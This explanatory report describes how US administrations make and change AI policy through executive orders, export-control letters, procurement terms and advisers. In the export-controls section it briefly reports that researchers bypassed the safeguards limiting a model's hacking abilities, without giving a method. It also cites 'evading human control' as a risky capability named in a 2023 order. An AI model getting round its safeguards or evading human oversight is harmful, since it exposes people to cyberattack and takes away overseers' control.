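# How a US administration's position on AI regulation is formed and how it changes

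## How the executive branch makes AI policy

A US administration's position on AI regulation is what the president and the president's officials say and do about the companies that build AI. Congress writes the laws, and the executive branch (the president, the White House staff and the federal departments) carries them out. Where Congress has left a gap, the president has some room to act alone. The gap is wide for frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* still listed compulsory testing before release as something Congress might consider. Most federal policy on these models has come from presidential orders, agency programmes and agreements with companies, all of which a president can change faster than Congress can change a law.

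President Joe Biden signed a broad executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. But by December 2026, Trump's officials were agreeing on deadlines for six technology companies to hire outside safety auditors.

### The offices

The president decides AI policy, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, manages the flow of people and documents to the president. Several staff bodies in the Executive Office of the President work on AI. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), under Michael Kratsios, gives scientific and technical advice. The National Security Council aligns the positions of the defence, diplomatic and intelligence agencies. The National Cyber Director coordinates the defence of computer networks across government.

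The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) assembles the president's budget, so its staff see what every department is doing and what it costs. The political scientist Rudalevige (2020) writes that OMB has unmatched information about the executive branch and "real (though hardly omnipotent) leverage" over departments. Inside OMB, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the regulations that agencies want to issue.

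The departments have the staff, the programmes and most of the legal powers. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives a fair picture of how they divide the work. In it Trump set nine tasks, mostly on cybersecurity, and the Congressional Research Service lists who leads each one:

- The Treasury leads on a clearinghouse for information about AI-related security flaws, and on a voluntary framework under which companies disclose their models.
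- The National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense (which the administration also calls the Department of War), leads the classified tests that decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", the order's category for models with strong cyber abilities.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, leads on protecting civilian federal networks.

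The Department of Commerce leads none of the nine, and its standards institute, NIST, has a supporting role in one. Yet much of the testing happens at Commerce. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the department manages the voluntary reviews that top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have gone through. Its testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. CAISI's role is not apparent from the June order alone.

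Most departments also have a chief AI officer. The post began with Biden's 2023 order, and Trump's budget office kept it. These officers manage the government's own use of AI and do not regulate companies. The posts are not always filled. GovCIO Media's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, updated in October 2026, listed "Unknown" for six agencies, including Homeland Security and Justice.

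The "AI czar" is the informal name for whichever official the president puts in charge of coordinating AI policy. No statute creates the post. A czar usually cannot issue a rule, spend money or command a department, and has influence only because the president listens and other officials know it. David Sacks, Trump's first AI czar, did the job part-time while keeping his position at the investment firm Craft Ventures, and left in March 2026 when he had used up his allotted 130 days.

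His successor, Jay Clayton, is also the director of national intelligence. That office has legal powers, but only over intelligence agencies. In October 2026 Trump put Clayton in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its other members include Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and Wiles and has 120 days to do its work. Some members have powers of their own (Ferguson's commission can sue a company that deceives its customers), but the task force itself can only coordinate, persuade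 and recommend.

### An executive order from idea to signature

An executive order is a signed presidential directive to federal agencies. It binds private firms only through a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. John F. Kennedy set the usual process for drafts in a 1962 executive order, and later presidents have amended only its details.

An executive order can start with a president who asks an official to write it, or with an agency that wants a policy to apply across government but has no authority to bind other agencies (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). Whoever writes the first draft then sends it to OMB with a letter explaining its purpose and effect.

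Most of the rewriting happens at OMB. *A Norm Restored?*, by Bale, a former OMB official, describes the process. OMB's lawyers may first show the draft order to their own budget examiners and regulatory analysts, many of whom have served five or more presidents. Then they circulate it to the agencies. Agencies object that they have no money for the task, that a rival agency is taking their territory, or that a statute forbids what the draft tells them to do. Officials argue over single words, because a word can expand or limit what an agency may do. Many orders go through at least three drafts, with a round of comments on each. OMB mediates the disputes, though it gives the drafter considerable deference. If agencies still disagree, OMB calls their senior officials together, and an official whom the president knows and trusts can win the argument over one with weaker connections.

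Once the wording is settled, the draft goes to the Office of Legal Counsel, whose Justice Department lawyers check its form and legality. The White House staff secretary then makes sure the president's other senior aides have seen it, and passes it to the president with the lawyers' certification and a memo on any remaining disagreement. If the president signs, the Office of the Federal Register publishes the order, except for some directives that affect only federal agencies and their staff.

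Only the president can veto a draft executive order. *Executive Order 11030* (1962), as published by the Office of the Federal Register, allows a draft to go to the president even if the OMB director or the attorney general disapproves it, provided a statement of their reasons goes with it. Officials can still change the wording or delay the draft, and OMB sometimes delays one when the news makes it awkward.

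A president in a hurry can also skip the whole procedure. Richards found no legal consequence for doing so, and presidents have issued significant orders that way. In January 2017, staff of Trump's Domestic Policy Council wrote the order that restricted entry from seven majority-Muslim countries, and it apparently never reached OMB. Bale says the Justice Department cleared the text, but Richards cites a *New York Times* report of "little or no legal review". Afterwards, OMB's career staff stopped seeing drafts and learned of new orders when everyone else did, until Biden restored the review.

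An order renaming AI took the shortest recent route to becoming policy. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". On 29 September, about a week after the speech, he signed an order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order cites no consultation apart from that poll, which drew some 50,000 votes.

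The way a draft policy is reviewed matters to anyone trying to influence an administration, because it determines who can change the draft. Dozens of officials have a chance to soften a draft or add many exceptions if it circulates through the agencies three times, while only a few aides decide the outcome if it stays among them.

### Agency rules

The other way to make policy is for an agency to write a regulation, using authority that Congress has given it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency normally publishes a proposedText, invites written comments from the public, answers the significant ones and publishes a final version. Lawyers call this process notice and comment. OIRA reviews the more important drafts. *Rulemaking Requirements from the Executive Office of the President*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, names OIRA as the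 lead office for White House requirements on rulemaking. A major rule commonly takes more than a year and can take several.

Presidents can influence this process but do not control it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reviewed a plan for White House supervision of rulemaking. Its *Proposed Executive Order Entitled “Federal Regulation”* concluded that most of the plan was constitutional, partly because it did not take away functions that the law gives to particular agencies. When a statute assigns a decision to an agency, the president has to work through the agency's head.

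Courts also treat executive orders and agency rules differently. Judges do not review a president's own actions under the Administrative Procedure Act, although opponents can use the act to challenge what an agency does to carry out an order. They can challenge an agency rule under the act as soon as it becomes final. But a rule is harder to undo than an order. A later president can cancel an order with a signature, and Biden's AI order lasted less than fifteen months. To repeal a final rule, an agency must normally go through notice and comment again.

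### Four steps

Speeches and headlines are a poor measure of how far an administration has moved. A better one is what happens to a company that refuses to go along, and on that test government positions fall on a scale of four steps:

1. **Statement.** Officials give a speech, publish a strategy or set up a committee. A company need do nothing.
2. **Voluntary arrangement.** Companies make a commitment to the government, with no legal penalty written into it for breaking it.
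3. **Condition on contracts, grants or licences.** A company that refuses loses federal money, business or permission.
4. **Binding rule.** The government can enforce the requirement by law against the company, whether or not the company wants anything from it.

The steps overlap in places. A chip maker that needs an export licence can avoid its conditions only by not exporting, so for some firms the licence comes close to step 4. Officials in the Trump administration make a similar case for step 2. Curi reports that Kupor and others believe outside audits and reports to company boards have consequences under securities law that rival traditional oversight. This is partly true, since a company that misleads its investors about an audit is in legal trouble. But a company that openly missed its safety deadline would not, for that reason alone, have broken any law, so such pledges stay on step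 2.

An administration's tone can differ from the steps it takes, because different people produce them for different audiences. The best example is the June 2026 order. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treated it as a break with the past, while the Congressional Research Service thought that it "broadly appears to continue" the existing approach of voluntary tests and partnerships. There is support for both views. The tone had changed, since an administration that had begun by revoking its predecessor's safety order was now asking companies for up to 30 days with their new models before wider release. But NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before release. Trump's order gave such access presidential backing and gave the security agencies a much larger role in it, but a company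 could still decline. The difference between tone and action is clearer in the renaming order. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) had the title "Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence", but the legal definition of the technology did not change.

Policy can also change while the official language stays almost the same, and this draws less notice. By early July 2026 the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service mentions this in one sentence at the end of a paper about an order that avoids licensing. A command to a single company is not a general regulation, but it belongs on step 4 if the government could enforce it. Yet on 29 September, when six companies signed a non-binding safety agreement at the White House (the September accord), Vance was still praising the administration's preference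 for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

A position can also become stricter without moving to another step. The accord at first had no deadlines. On 3 December 2026, the task force and the six companies agreed to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor in place by the end of the year, and minimum internal standards a month later, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines make failure easier to spot, but the pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

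### Dated events on the scale

The dates of Trump's executive orders up to June 2026 come from the administration's list on its website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. Where a president removed a measure, the table gives that measure's step.

| Date | Event | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which tells Commerce to require reports from developers of the most powerful models | 4 |
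| August 2024 | The AI Safety Institute signs testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | 2 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | 4, removed |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs the deregulation order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" | 1 |
| 23 July 2025 | Trump sets terms on ideological bias for AI that federal agencies buy | 3 |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump orders pressure on state AI laws, partly through federal grants | 3, on states |
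| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with voluntary pre-release testing | 2 |
| 5 June 2026 | Trump sets reliability and control standards for AI that national security agencies adopt | 3 |
| By 9 July 2026 | The administration requires Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model | 4 |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump orders agencies to say "super intelligence" | 1 |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the September accord | 2 |
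| 4 October 2026 | Trump names Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force | 1 |
| 3 December 2026 | The task force and the six companies agree deadlines under the accord | 2 |

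## What a president can order without Congress

An executive order must rest on a power granted by the Constitution or a statute. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that neither the Constitution nor any statute allowed the seizure. Judges still use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

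Lawyers for a president who wants to regulate AI therefore begin by looking for a statute. Congress has passed none on the safety of frontier models, so they borrow from laws on other subjects. They have seven main tools:

| Tool | Legal source | Whom it binds | Speed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | 1950 statute on industry and national defence | Companies whose work the president can tie to national defence | Days for an order, months for a reporting rule | A court finds that the demand goes beyond the statute |
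| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Anyone who sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national | Hours | A court finds that using a model remotely is not an "export" |
| Procurement terms | Federal contracting law | Companies that want federal contracts | Weeks to months | The company gives up the contract |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Two statutes on the security of federal purchases | One supplier, and contractors that use its products in federal work | Days | A court finds retaliation or too little evidence of risk |
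| Grant conditions | The statute that funds the grant | Whoever takes the money | The next round of grants | The recipient declines, or the statute does not allow the condition |
| Enforcement of existing law | Consumer-protection law, for example | Companies that have already broken that law | Months to years | There is no violation to pursue |
| Voluntary agreement | None needed | Nobody, strictly speaking | Days to weeks | The company walks away |

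### The Defense Production Act and Biden's reporting duty

Two parts of the Defense Production Act matter for AI. Title I lets the president move government orders to the front of a company's queue, make a company accept a contract, and control how it distributes goods and services. Title VII lets the government collect information from industry. Agencies regularly have their orders filled first, but the other Title I powers are largely untested, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*.

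Biden used Title VII in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The definition also covered models with safety filters, and its examples of such tasks included helping a novice make a biological weapon, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control.

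Capabilities like these are hard to measure in advance, so the order also set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) used in training, which was above the estimated total for any model then on the market. Companies training a model above that threshold had to tell the government about their training runs, cybersecurity and safety test results (Bloomberg Law, *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight*, 2023). But they did not have to pass a test, and the Commerce Department could not hold a model back.

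Critics said the order did not fit the statute. A paper from the Mercatus Center pointed out that Biden's concerns included algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs, which have little to do with national defence. The Washington Times (2024) reported that members of the House Oversight Committee split over whether the order was an illegal abuse of power. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) describes Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the act. It says that the title's power to collect information is usually read as a power to inspect a firm's books and records to find weak points in supply chains.

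The objection about discrimination and jobs seems weaker than the one about Title VII, because the reporting duty itself dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. It is harder to argue that Congress meant officials to monitor a new technology permanently when it gave them a way to survey factories.

No court settled the question. Commerce proposed a lasting version of the reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The act remained in force after the revocation. Congress had last extended it to September 2026, and Trump invoked it again on 22 October 2026, this time for oil and fuel production, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026).

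### Export controls

Export control law lets an administration act much faster. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had switched both off for all users worldwide.

The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive technology leaves the country. Sharing the technology with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. Commerce normally lists controlled items in a public regulation, but it can also tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. It does this through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

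Under the June letter, no foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the models without a licence. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so Americans lost access too. The department had also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

The letter followed a warning from another US company, reportedly Amazon, that researchers had found a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable's hacking abilities. David Sacks, by then the former AI czar, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the flaw was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable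 5 export restrictions*).

The legal basis was thin in places. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the difficulties:

- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export.
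- One of the two provisions in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered every country.

In January 2026 the House had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought Commerce lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but Commerce withdrew the controls so soon that the court may never rule on these points.

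Such letters are harder to contest because Commerce does not publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* objected that the Anthropic letter left the industry and the public guessing about the threat. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution.

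The letter probably affected other companies too. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a wide launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that a request made two weeks after the Anthropic letter was voluntary in name only. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step toward wider access, and there is no public evidence that officials threatened the company. Still, any lab that received such a request in late June knew what Commerce could do to it overnight.

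### The government as a buyer

A president has more freedom to set terms for what the government buys. Agencies can write safety tests or reliability standards into their contracts, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline to sell. Agencies can also attach conditions to grants, but only where the funding statute allows it. Trump's Executive Order 14365 uses grants to pressure states that regulate AI. Grants give a president little leverage over the frontier labs, which get most of their money from investors and customers.

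The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. Anthropic sold its model Claude to the military on condition that nobody used it for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon originally agreed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reported that officials threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, label the company a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to take what the government wanted.

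Rozenshtein points out that the second and third threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a danger to the military and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic" (quoted in Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026). Both men made these announcements on social media without citing any legal authority.

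The formal documents followed in March and were narrower than the posts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Hegseth signed a formal finding of risk on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from department systems within 180 days. Contractors could not use Claude in their defence work, but Anthropic could still sell to everyone else.

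Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The case under section 3252 of Title 10, which covers defence purchasing, went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. Lin blocked the designation on 26 March. She found that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). In August she ruled the designation unlawful (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

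The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court refused in April to pause the designation and upheld it 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the contract allowed, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

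The two courts applied different laws and also read Anthropic's conduct differently. Lin saw no evidence that a company insisting on limits in its contract would sabotage its product. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the department could act on its fear of sabotage without waiting for proof.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse thought the court would probably grant the request because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now the Pentagon's exclusion stands under the 2018 act.

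The exclusion has done little to regulate AI. Anthropic lost defence work because of it, but went to court instead of accepting the terms. By the spring, the White House was drafting guidance to let other agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's newer models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

### What a voluntary promise is worth in court

A company that breaks a voluntary agreement can still get into legal trouble for what it has told investors and customers about it.

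Securities law lets regulators and shareholders sue a company that deceives investors about something important, such as an audit that never happened. The rule against fraud also covers private companies when they sell shares.

Promises are harder to enforce, since a lab that breaks a promise it meant to keep has not lied. A 1995 statute also protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies if they come with proper warnings. The confidence in securities law that Curi found among Trump officials is therefore much better justified for false reports than for missed deadlines. Reports to company boards may also matter because Delaware law, which governs many large companies, lets shareholders sue directors who knowingly ignore clear warnings.

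Consumer-protection law works similarly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it has long treated a company's published privacy policy as a promise to customers. Facebook settled such a case in 2011 and accepted an order about its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC usually responds to a first broken promise with an order but no fine, so a large penalty can take years.

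The commission could easily bring a case against a lab that advertises its models as government-tested but skips the tests. A lab can lower that risk by keeping its public promises vague or making none. The commission would also have to choose to bring the case, and its chairman sits on the president's AI task force.

### How courts limit these tools

Youngstown is the oldest of several limits on what a president can order. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts strike down an agency's action if the agency lacked authority, skipped a required procedure or failed to give a reasoned explanation. Judge Lin found the Pentagon's action against Anthropic probably arbitrary as well as retaliatory.

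Under the major questions doctrine, judges require clear wording from Congress before they accept that an agency has a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to limit how the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate power plants. In 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the court ended Chevron deference, a forty-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, so an administration that uses an old law to regulate AI can no longer win just by showing that its reading is reasonable.

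Emergency powers have narrowed too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that presidents use for sanctions, did not authorise Trump's emergency tariffs. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) had ranked the act among the most promising existing powers over frontier AI, alongside the Defense Production Act and export controls, but it looks less promising since the ruling.

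These doctrines matter most when a statute is vague. Courts may still defer to an official where Congress has clearly given that official the power to make national security judgements, as in the 2018 supply-chain act. Courts are also slow. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to decide whether the Pentagon's designation was lawful, while Anthropic's models were available again within three weeks of the June letter.

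### Mandatory testing by tomorrow

A president can use an executive order to direct CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, to prepare to test every frontier model before its release, but cannot use one to force a lab to hand over models or anything else.

A president could use Title VII of the Defense Production Act to require reports similar to those Biden required. These would cover tests the companies had run themselves. Ball and Frazier conclude that forcing a company to disclose the model itself does not fit neatly into any part of the act.

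Title I goes further, since it can give the government priority access to a model that is already on sale. Commerce's regulations normally let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply, which arguably includes an unreleased model, but Commerce could override that default. The president's lawyers could also argue that the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary covers a delay before public release. Judges would then have to read a Korean War statute as authorizing a licensing system for AI, and the major questions doctrine is meant to block that kind of claim.

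The emergency laws are a worse fit. The 1977 act deals with foreign threats and foreign interests in property, and the Communications Act of 1934 covers control of communications in wartime and similar emergencies. Ball and Frazier dismiss applying either law to AI as a stretched reading that courts would probably reject.

Only export controls could plausibly stop a model's release within a day. Commerce could send every lab a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, then grant the licence once CAISI had finished its tests. Most labs would have to wait for the licence because they have foreign users and staff. A lab that could limit its model to US citizens and permanent residents would not need one, and any lab could raise the objections that Anthropic's customer has already raised in court. The plan might work for a few weeks and then fail.

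The president has firmer legal authority over federal purchasing, but that authority reaches less far. The president can order agencies not to buy untested models, though new contract terms take longer than a day, and a lab could still release an untested model to the public. To exclude a lab from the supply chain for refusing testing, officials would have to find that its products endanger government systems. If officials had also attacked the lab for criticising them, Lin's ruling would help the lab in court. The Federal Trade Commission could pursue a lab that lied about testing, but it has no general power to order tests in advance.

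A president can also ask labs to cooperate voluntarily. Ball and Frazier propose that labs give CAISI their models two or three weeks before release, so that the government can help hospitals, towns and companies repair their defences. The Commerce Department already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in the spring of 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A president could have most of the leading American labs in such a programme almost at once, but any of them could leave, and new competitors would not have to join.

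Only a statute could give officials lasting and legally secure powers to make every developer submit its models for testing, whoever its customers are, and to block the release to Americans of any model that fails. Congress would also have to set the standard for passing, the penalties and the appeals process. The Institute for Law & AI, which published the memo by Bullock et al., concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models "would almost certainly require new legislation". In June 2026, Amodei argued that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism, days before Commerce shut down two of his own company's models. By July, the Congressional Research Service could cite a House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

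## How advisers form and change a president's position

Legal powers over AI go unused until a president decides to use them. Presidents depend on advisers for advice on whether to do so, because no president has time to study the technical evidence on each new model. Aides sort through much of it beforehand. They influence the decision by helping to choose appointees, controlling which options reach the president, framing those options, and being the last to speak to the president before the decision.

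### How advisers gain influence

Appointments probably matter most. A president who puts a venture capitalist in charge of AI policy will keep hearing how a rule looks to an investor, and the appointee will bring in like-minded staff. But an adviser's influence is hard to measure because presidents tend to pick people who already agree with them. A president who always takes an adviser's advice might have made the same decisions without it.

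Advisers also decide which options the president sees. In *Fear* (2018), the journalist Bob Woodward reports that Gary Cohn, Trump's chief economic adviser in 2017, took a letter ending a trade agreement with South Korea off the president's desk before Trump could sign it. The agreement survived in amended form. Aides usually limit the options by leaving a proposal out of a memo or sending it back for another round of comments.

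The wording of a choice can matter as much as its content. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the students who read the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, compared with only 22% of a second group who read the same outcomes as deaths. A president with a staff may not respond as students did to a questionnaire, but choices about AI policy can also be worded in different ways. An aide can present a testing programme as slowing American companies in their competition with China, or as protecting American banks from hackers.

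Timing also matters, because the last adviser to reach the president can make a case with nobody there to reply. On 21 May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an AI order that, as Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) put it, "couldn't survive a few last-minute calls".

### Three theories of presidential advice

Political scientists have studied these habits since the 1960s, mostly in foreign policy, where the archives are good.

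Richard Neustadt, who had worked in Truman's White House, argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that presidents achieve little by giving orders. Cabinet secretaries and agency heads have their own legal duties, careers and allies in Congress, so the president has to persuade them that what he wants is also good for them. Neustadt examined three cases in which a president did give orders. Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur and seized the steel mills, and Dwight Eisenhower sent troops to desegregate a school in Little Rock. Neustadt argued that all three were painful last resorts after persuasion had failed. He also warned presidents against relying on a single source of advice, because no adviser has quite the same interests as the president.

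Neustadt's theory predicts that a president's position will hold only where departments have their own reasons to carry it out. William Howell objected in *Power without Persuasion* (2003) that presidents often act alone, and that Congress and the courts seldom stop them. Each view fits part of AI policy. Trump could revoke Biden's order alone, but to run a testing programme he needs engineers at Commerce, analysts at the National Security Agency and companies willing to hand over their models.

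Alexander George was more interested in how advisers argue with one another. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he proposed that presidents should hear rival advisers argue in front of them, with a neutral manager to keep the contest fair. He set three conditions:

- No side has a great advantage in information, staff, skill or standing with the president.
- The president takes part, and follows the argument closely enough to regulate it.
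- There is enough time for the debate.

The manager's job is to help the weaker side make its case, bring in outsiders when everyone agrees too quickly, and keep any one department from controlling the information. George thought a manager who also campaigned for a policy could not do this properly. His theory predicts that if the conditions are missing, the president will not hear a serious objection until after the decision.

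The best-known evidence is John Burke and Fred Greenstein's *How Presidents Test Reality* (1989), which compares two decisions about Vietnam. In 1954 Eisenhower's advisers debated intervention at an orderly series of meetings, and he stayed out. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson sent ground troops after discussions in which nobody made him face the basic choice. His vice president, Hubert Humphrey, wrote a memo against escalation, and Johnson stopped inviting him to the important meetings. The comparison supports George, but Johnson had inherited a commitment that Eisenhower had not, and his ally was close to collapse, so better meetings might have led to the same decision.

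In *Managing the White House* (1974), Richard Tanner Johnson sorted whole White Houses into types, covering the six presidents from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon.

| System | How advice reaches the president | Example | Expected benefit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Up a hierarchy, through a chief of staff | Eisenhower, Nixon | Orderly decisions that save the president's time | Staff may filter out bad news |
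| Competitive | From aides with overlapping jobs who fight for approval | Roosevelt | More ideas and more information | Feuds, leaks and heavy demands on the president |
| Collegial | From a small team that works with the president | Kennedy | Solutions that combine several views | The team may stop disagreeing |

The types are useful descriptions but poor predictors of results. John F. Kennedy and his advisers approved the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, and he and many of the same advisers handled the missile crisis well in 1962. Most presidents also use different systems for different subjects.

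The president's own knowledge may explain more about how much freedom advisers have. *No Substitute for Experience* (Elizabeth Saunders, 2017) compares the two wars against Iraq. George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush shared several senior advisers, but the father, who had long experience of foreign policy, checked their work much more closely than the son. No president has comparable experience of frontier AI, so advisers on that subject probably have unusual freedom.

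### How advisers made the 2025 policy

Trump's first administration favoured light regulation of AI. Michael Kratsios, then the government's chief technology officer, promoted guidance in 2020 that told agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly hinder it. Trump sounded less sure in February 2024, when he told Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". That July, the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's AI order.

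David Sacks, a technology investor and podcast host, held a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco in June. He was also close to JD Vance, according to Fortune (2024). In December Trump named Sacks his AI and crypto czar. *Tech VC to be Trump's PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto 'Czar'* (McKenzie, 2024) reported that Trump also picked Sacks to lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts. Trump chose Kratsios to run the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, as a senior adviser on AI.

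Sacks and his colleagues had more influence over what replaced Biden's order than over its repeal. Republicans had promised to repeal it five months before Sacks had a job in the administration, and it had little chance of surviving under any likely adviser. The Week's *AI* nonetheless carries an account from The Verge in which Trump repealed the order on Sacks's advice.

Three days after the repeal, Trump issued Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his science adviser (Kratsios), his special adviser for AI and crypto (Sacks) and his national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan. They had to coordinate with the budget director and with the president's economic and domestic policy advisers. Other departments took part only if the science adviser and the national security adviser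 thought them relevant.

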